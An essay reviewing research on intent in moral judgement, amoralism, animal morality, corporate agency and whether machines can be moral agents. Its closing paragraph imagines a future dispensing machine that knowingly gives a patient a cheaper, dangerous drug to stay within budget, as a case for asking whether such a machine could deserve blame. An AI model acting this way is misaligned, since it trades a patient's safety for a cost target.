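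The comparison isn't entirely fair, because drinking urine is stranger than poisoning someone and mostly affects the person who does it. In 2020, Kupfer and two colleagues matched the stories more closely. In one pair, someone who is about to get out of a full lift either presses the buttons for every floor or farts. With 14 pairs, they found no significant difference in how much intent mattered. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated the study with 226 people and 70 pairs and found a small difference. They calculated that the 2020 study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they were looking for, and that its result is also significant under a more suitable statistical test.

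Kupfer and colleagues still say in their review that intent matters equally for both kinds of act, but the remaining disagreement is narrow. Both sides now accept that people care whether someone did a disgusting thing on purpose, and the large difference in the early studies came at least partly from the choice of stories.

### Ten societies

Most of this research has involved people in rich Western countries. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. In the stories, a man takes someone else's bag, poisons a well, hits somebody or eats a forbidden food. Sometimes he acts on purpose or has a motive, and sometimes he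 acts by accident or has a reason not to do it.

On average, an intentional or motivated act had five times the odds of a harsher rating, but the odds were 20 times higher for theft, 7 times for poisoning the well and only 1.5 times for the forbidden food. The effect also varied widely between societies. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

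The participants also judged a man who hits someone for various reasons. In virtually every society, including Yasawa, people largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles they were also lenient if he was mentally ill or wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, but on Yasawa they were not. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed toughening people up was praiseworthy. This suggests that few people share Rosen's view that honest moral ignorance excuses. It doesn't test Rosen's own example, though, because the ancient slaveholder had never heard anyone question slavery, whereas this man disagrees with everyone around him.

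Barrett and colleagues concluded that people everywhere take some account of an agent's reasons, but not necessarily in the same way or for the same wrongs. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against dividing cultures into those that judge minds and those that judge only results. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people carefully distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, and breaking it on purpose, which can lead to a village assembly and punitive damages. Americans, too, can be guilty of selling alcohol to a minor whatever they believed about the customer's age.

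Rules that ignore intent may also have a purpose other than blame. One survey of ethnographic records found that 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had rules of strict liability, usually for killing. Barrett and Saxe argue that such rules often exist to compensate victims. A family can demand payment for an accidental death without thinking the killer is wicked. Intent is also sometimes hard to prove. In legal disputes among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, people argue that only God can know why somebody did wrong. Abelard, who gave great weight to intentions, said much the same about human courts.

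Religion makes a difference too. In *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, Wormley, Moon and colleagues surveyed 833 people in five countries about a man who entertains thoughts of an affair. They confirmed an earlier finding that American Protestants judge immoral thoughts as harshly as immoral acts, while American Jews do not. Americans were generally more tolerant of such thoughts than members of the same religious group in other countries. So even people who agree that morality depends on the mind can disagree about whether a man does wrong before he decides to act.

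### What surveys can settle

Experiments can refute claims about what people think. For example, they show that not everybody excuses honest accidents. Many people in Yasawa don't, and neither do a few of the visitors to Cushman's website. But agreement does not make a moral judgement true. A survey in Huckleberry Finn's town would have found that nearly everyone thought helping Jim escape was stealing.

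Experiments can also give us reason to distrust a judgement by showing what it depends on. In a study by Mark Alicke that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people judged a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. They saw his state of mind as more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. In another study, strong political partisans in the United States gave less weight to an excuse if the wrongdoer supported the other side. Stories about terror bombers and murderous husbands have villains in them, so people's verdicts on the acts may partly reflect what they think of the men, as Thomson suspected.

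That doesn't prove Thomson right. To say that people's dislike of a bomber distorts their view of the bombing is to assume that his aims don't affect whether it is wrong, but McMahan thinks they do. People also withhold some blame from Jenny when her partner picks up the wrong piece of metal, but this is easier to dismiss, because hardly anyone would defend it on reflection. The case of Hal and Peter is harder, because many people will still believe, after thinking it over, that Peter deserves a longer sentence. Learning how they came to believe this doesn't settle whether they should stop believing it.

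## Agents said to be amoral

The people in Cushman's and Knobe's stories are ordinary adults, who presumably know right from wrong. Some other agents do not care about morality, or may be unable to. People call psychopaths, toddlers, dogs, companies and computer programs amoral, though not always for the same reason.

### The landlord who doesn't care

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is usually someone who judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, there is considerable debate about whether such a person is possible. Internalists think that sincerely judging an act to be wrong involves at least some motivation not to do it, so the supposed amoralist is only repeating what other people call the act. Externalists think that a person can make the judgement without being motivated by it.

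Suppose a landlord knows that the boiler in one of his flats leaks carbon monoxide but leaves it unrepaired to save money. He cheerfully tells a friend that he knows this is wrong. His tenants fall ill. Internalists and externalists will disagree about whether he really thinks he is doing wrong, but neither side has reason to doubt that his conduct is wrong.

The landlord can't opt out of morality the way a bored chess player can escape the rules of chess by quitting. Bernard Williams, who disliked this feature of morality, wrote that the moral law "allows no emigration". A simple explanation is that the rule against poisoning tenants exists for their sake, and they need clean air whatever their landlord cares about.

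Milo accordingly counted amorality as one kind of immorality. *The Phenomenon of Amoralism* (Zavaliy, 2008) sets out Milo's six types of immorality, which differ in what the wrongdoer believes and wants. A different landlord can illustrate each type.

| Milo's type | A landlord of this type |
|---|---|
| Perverse wickedness | Thinks it is right to let tenants look after themselves |
| Moral negligence | Has never had the boiler inspected, though he should have |
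| Amorality | Has no thoughts about right or wrong either way |
| Preferential wickedness | Knows it is wrong but would rather have the money |
| Moral weakness | Means to pay, gives in to temptation and feels guilty |
| Moral indifference | Knows it is wrong, and this makes no difference to him |

All six landlords act wrongly, and none has to aim to do wrong. The amoral one has no moral intentions, good or bad, but he intends to save money at his tenants' expense.

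Other philosophers use "amoralist" more broadly. Richard Garner defined amoralists as people who deny that morality contains any objective rules or values. Zavaliy objects that this puts honest, kind people who have doubts about the foundations of ethics in the same category as serial killers. Zavaliy instead defines amoralists as people who reject the authority of moral reasons and systematically act without regard to accepted moral standards. But an anthropologist staying with a tribe whose moral code requires men to eat before women isn't amoral if she ignores the rule, so Zavaliy concludes that a person is amoral only if the morality they disregard is justified.

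Amoralists interest philosophers partly because they seem to offer an alternative way to live. Williams (1993), in *The amoralist*, a chapter first published in 1972, argued that this alternative is less attractive than it looks. An amoralist with no concern for anyone is a psychopath, who appals rather than tempts us. But if the landlord would drive across the country at night to help his brother, he already knows what it is to act for another person's sake, and Williams thought such a man needs no fundamentally new kind of experience to be part of morality. On the features view of moral worth, he may even deserve some credit for helping his brother, though the thought that it is right never moves him.

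Psychopaths are a harder case, because some of them may be unable to respond to moral reasons. Dorsey (2016), in *Amorality*, argued that some actions have no moral status, so they are not even permissible. Roughly, Dorsey thinks a moral reason applies to what someone does only if that person can act on it. This gives a sensible result for a baby who pulls off her grandfather's glasses. But if some psychopaths can't be moved by other people's pain, the view seems to imply that their murders have no moral status either, which is very hard to believe. More plausibly, the murders are wrong and the incapacity, if real, affects only how much blame the murderer deserves.

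Zavaliy doesn't think psychopathy removes blame. Psychopaths are not usually out of touch with reality, and some talk fluently about guilt and remorse. Zavaliy traces their condition to a basic mistake about good and evil more than to missing emotions, and argues against treating a psychopath as a badly wired machine. Harman similarly holds that the ancient slaveholder, who knows what he is doing to his slaves, is to blame even though he does not see that it is wrong.

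### Toddlers and rescue dogs

Milo made one exception to the rule that amoral people are immoral. A very young child who sticks a pin into her baby brother has no idea that this is wrong, and Milo called her amoral but not blameworthy. Zavaliy prefers "pre-moral", because "amoral" sounds like an accusation.

The word "pre-moral" also suggests that the child will change. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) points out that we may tell off both children and dogs for fighting in a park without holding either morally responsible, but that we treat the children partly as what they are becoming. Parents make a two-year-old say sorry long before she can mean it because saying it is one way she learns to mean it, which nobody expects of a dog.

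Some animals nevertheless behave in ways that look moral. After a vehicle hit a dog on a busy highway in Chile, another dog wove through the traffic and dragged the unconscious animal to safety. An elephant called Grace tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and seemed distressed when she couldn't. Delon calls such stories anecdotes but thinks laboratory and field studies increasingly support them.

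The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that these animals may be acting morally. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* ("Can animals be moral?"), Rowlands (2012) distinguishes three kinds of being. Moral patients are beings whose interests matter, moral subjects are sometimes moved to act by moral considerations, and moral agents are responsible for what they do. Every agent is a subject, but Rowlands thinks that some animals are subjects without being agents.

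1. A being is a moral subject if moral considerations sometimes move it to act.
2. Moral considerations can move a being by way of its emotions.
3. An emotion has moral content if it is misguided unless some moral claim is true.
4. Some animals act on emotions with moral content.
5. So some animals are moral subjects.

A rabbit's fear of a snake illustrates the third step. The fear is misguided if the snake is harmless, so its correctness depends on the claim that the snake is dangerous, even though rabbits cannot think in sentences. In the same way, the Chilean dog's distress is misguided unless something is bad about his companion's situation. The definition needs tightening because, taken literally, it covers every emotion, including the rabbit's fear, since "cruelty is wrong" is true whatever the animal feels. Rowlands must mean a claim about the situation that the emotion responds to.

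Susana Monsó argues that an animal can behave morally out of empathy even if it can't think about other minds. Such an animal can find another's distress unpleasant and be moved to comfort it while responding only to how the other behaves.

### Whether moral action needs reflection

The traditional objection to calling animals moral is that they can't step back from what they want and ask whether it is a good reason to act. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks this ability is what makes human action moral. *Can Animals Be Moral?* (Pierce, 2013), a review of Rowlands's book on the subject, describes as orthodox the view that moral action requires the ability to reflect on one's motives, weigh alternatives and make a principled choice.

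According to Delon, Rowlands thinks the objection depends on three linked ideas: being able to scrutinise our motives gives us control over them, this control means that the motives make a claim on us that we can accept or reject, and only such motives can be moral. Rowlands disputes the first idea. If I control a motive only once I think about it, then I seem to control that thought only once I have a further thought about it. He uses the name "miracle-of-the-meta" for the belief that going up a level solves the problem.

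People also often act well without reflecting. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, Rowlands says that stopping to reflect might even be immoral in some situations. A father who sees his daughter fall into a canal jumps in, and examining his motives first would do him no credit.

Korsgaard's side can reply that the father is able to reflect even when he doesn't. He could ask himself the next day whether he was right to risk leaving his other children without a father, and the dog could not. This difference explains why we can ask the father to justify himself, but it doesn't show that his concern for his daughter at the edge of the canal was a different kind of motive from the dog's.

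In *Animal Morality*, Schrynemakers (2022) thinks that moral behaviour requires control but that control doesn't require self-awareness, because animals can unconsciously select from their motivations. A dog drawn both to a piece of meat by the road and to an injured companion might go to the companion. Such an animal can act morally out of concern but deserves no praise or blame, since it isn't aware of its reasons as reasons.

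In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) starts from Arpaly's idea that people deserve praise or blame for acting out of good or ill will, and asks what a being must be able to do to have either. He thinks good will consists in desires about other people's welfare, their autonomy or fairness towards them, all of which involve their mental states. Wanting someone to be better off, for instance, means wanting them to feel less pain or get what they desire. He concludes that basic moral agency requires only the ability to have desires about others' mental states. It doesn't require a particular personal history, control over one's actions, or knowledge that they are right or wrong.

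Nailer also describes a more demanding kind of moral agency, which he calls flexible. Flexible agents can use moral reasons to guide their behaviour, so they can justify what they do and try to become better people. Psychologists treat pretend play and mirror self-recognition in children as signs of the mental ability behind the basic kind, and understanding what other people believe as a sign of the more complex ability behind the flexible kind. Nailer tentatively concludes that children become basic moral agents at about 18 months and flexible ones no earlier than about three and a half years. A few other species may have the basic kind, but only humans have the flexible kind.

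Nailer and Monsó therefore disagree about the Chilean dog. Dogs don't usually recognise themselves in mirrors, so by Nailer's standard he probably isn't even a basic moral agent, while Monsó's approach allows that the rescue could have been moral. Monsó's view seems to fit the rescue better. If the dog wanted his companion out of the road for the companion's sake, it is hard to see why he must also have had a desire about what was in an unconscious animal's mind. But an animal that can't represent another's feelings may only want an unpleasant sight to go away, and Nailer's requirement excludes such cases.

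By Nailer's standard, a two-year-old who pinches her sister to make her cry deserves some blame. He means only a negative attitude towards her, not punishment. Most parents seem to think slightly worse of that child than of one who pinches to find out what happens.

### Whether animals could deserve blame

Rowlands says in the interview that holding animals responsible doesn't really make sense, and mentions the medieval practice of putting them on trial. Delon doubts that Rowlands can avoid holding them responsible. If people deserve praise and blame for the quality of their will, and the Chilean dog acts out of concern for another, then the dog shows a good will and should deserve praise. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee who torments a weaker one for fun should deserve blame. Making responsibility depend on reflection would avoid this conclusion, but it would bring back the requirement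 that Rowlands rejected. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many writers on animal morality think.

Treating animals as responsible might also be bad for them. Delon cites research by Jared Piazza and colleagues, who found that people give less moral consideration to animals they see as harmful, however intelligent or sensitive the animals are. Farmers already regard wolves and coyotes as a nuisance, and might treat these animals worse if they thought of them as wicked. This risk is a reason to be careful about calling animals immoral, but it isn't evidence that animals aren't immoral.

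Delon considers escaping the dilemma by saying that responsibility comes in degrees or that it has different faces. The second option seems more promising. Holding people responsible involves both thinking well or badly of them for what their acts show about them and demanding something from them, such as an explanation or an apology. We can think well of the dog for what he did, but it makes no sense to demand an apology from an orca. With adults we usually do both, so it is easy to overlook that we can do one without the other.

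### Companies

People who call companies amoral usually reason that a company is a legal device for making money. It has no feelings or conscience, so it can't want to hurt anyone or care about not hurting them. On this view, only the people who work for it can have such motives, and the company itself can't be greedy.

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that companies have something that works as an intention. A company has rules about who decides what, and policies that its decisions are supposed to serve. When the directors vote for a merger by following these rules, the company intends to merge, and its reason may be to enter a new market. One director may have voted for the merger to please a friend, but that is not the company's reason.

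A company's decision can differ from what most of its directors want. Suppose three directors of a car manufacturer are discussing a faulty brake.

| Director | Is the brake dangerous? | Can we afford a recall? | Should we recall the cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the last question, they reject the recall by two to one. But the company's rules may require them to vote on the first two questions separately and to recall the cars if both answers are yes. Each of those votes is two to one for yes, so the company recalls the cars although most of its directors oppose it. Philip Pettit has used votes of this kind to argue that groups can have judgements of their own.

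These arguments show that a company can have aims and reasons, but not that it can care about anyone. That may not matter much to whether it can act wrongly, since the landlord doesn't care about anyone in his flats either. A manufacturer that treats injured drivers purely as an expense is much more like him than like a cash register. It is harder to decide whether a company can deserve moral credit. A manufacturer that recalls its cars to protect its reputation is like Kant's shopkeeper. If its policy is to recall dangerous cars because drivers would otherwise die, whatever the effect on its reputation, it acts for the right reason in some sense, though without compassion.

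Blaming a company can also let people in it escape blame. If managers arrange things so that safety reports never reach the directors, the company may decide in ignorance, but the managers are to blame for that ignorance.

### Machines

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without having free will or mental states. They defined an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Suppose a hospital replaces its pharmacist with a machine, and the machine gives a patient the wrong medicine. If the machine works through a fixed list, it is not an agent, but if it learns from experience, it could be. Floridi and Sanders thought such a machine could be accountable without being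 responsible, which means that people can correct it or switch it off as the source of the harm, but it doesn't deserve blame.

This is a useful way to talk about machines that do unexpected damage, but it only identifies which systems can do good and harm on their own. It leaves open whether a machine could do wrong in the way the landlord does.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the large language models behind chatbots can't be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent who can commit to a course of action and recognise it as their own. This in turn requires thoughts that are about something for the thinker. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like thermometers in this way, because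 they learn statistical patterns and produce text by sampling from the probabilities of possible next words. People can judge what a model writes by moral standards, but the responsibility lies with those who design, deploy and use it.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those beliefs and desires. List thinks we should decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it that way, as judges do when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. He doesn't claim that any current system meets them.

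List and Keshet agree that randomness is not free will, but they disagree about how much a description of how a system works can show about its agency. List, quoting the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that humans consist of cells that don't understand anything, so being made of simple operations can't be enough to rule out agency. Keshet's description of how models work is also incomplete. Keshet says that developers don't use sampling in training, but they now commonly let models generate their own answers and then reinforce the better ones. This makes it harder to dismiss models as mere predictors of other people's text, though it doesn't disprove Keshet's strongest point, that a model's words mean nothing to the model.

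Even a machine that passed List's test might be an amoralist, because the landlord passes it too. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss what more a machine would need. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone capable of a sense of justice and of a conception of a good life. They argue that neither ability requires feelings, so a machine without feelings could in principle have both. They don't think that any current system does, or that these abilities will appear as systems improve unless developers deliberately build them in.

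If they are right, a machine could be moral in almost the opposite way to the Chilean dog, who may have the feelings but has no principles. It could also be immoral. Suppose a future dispensing machine had a sense of justice but, to stay within its budget, gave a patient a cheaper drug that it knew was dangerous. The patient could complain about the hospital, as he could today, and perhaps about the machine. But if the machine felt nothing, it could not feel guilty, and it is unclear what he would be asking of it when he blamed it.
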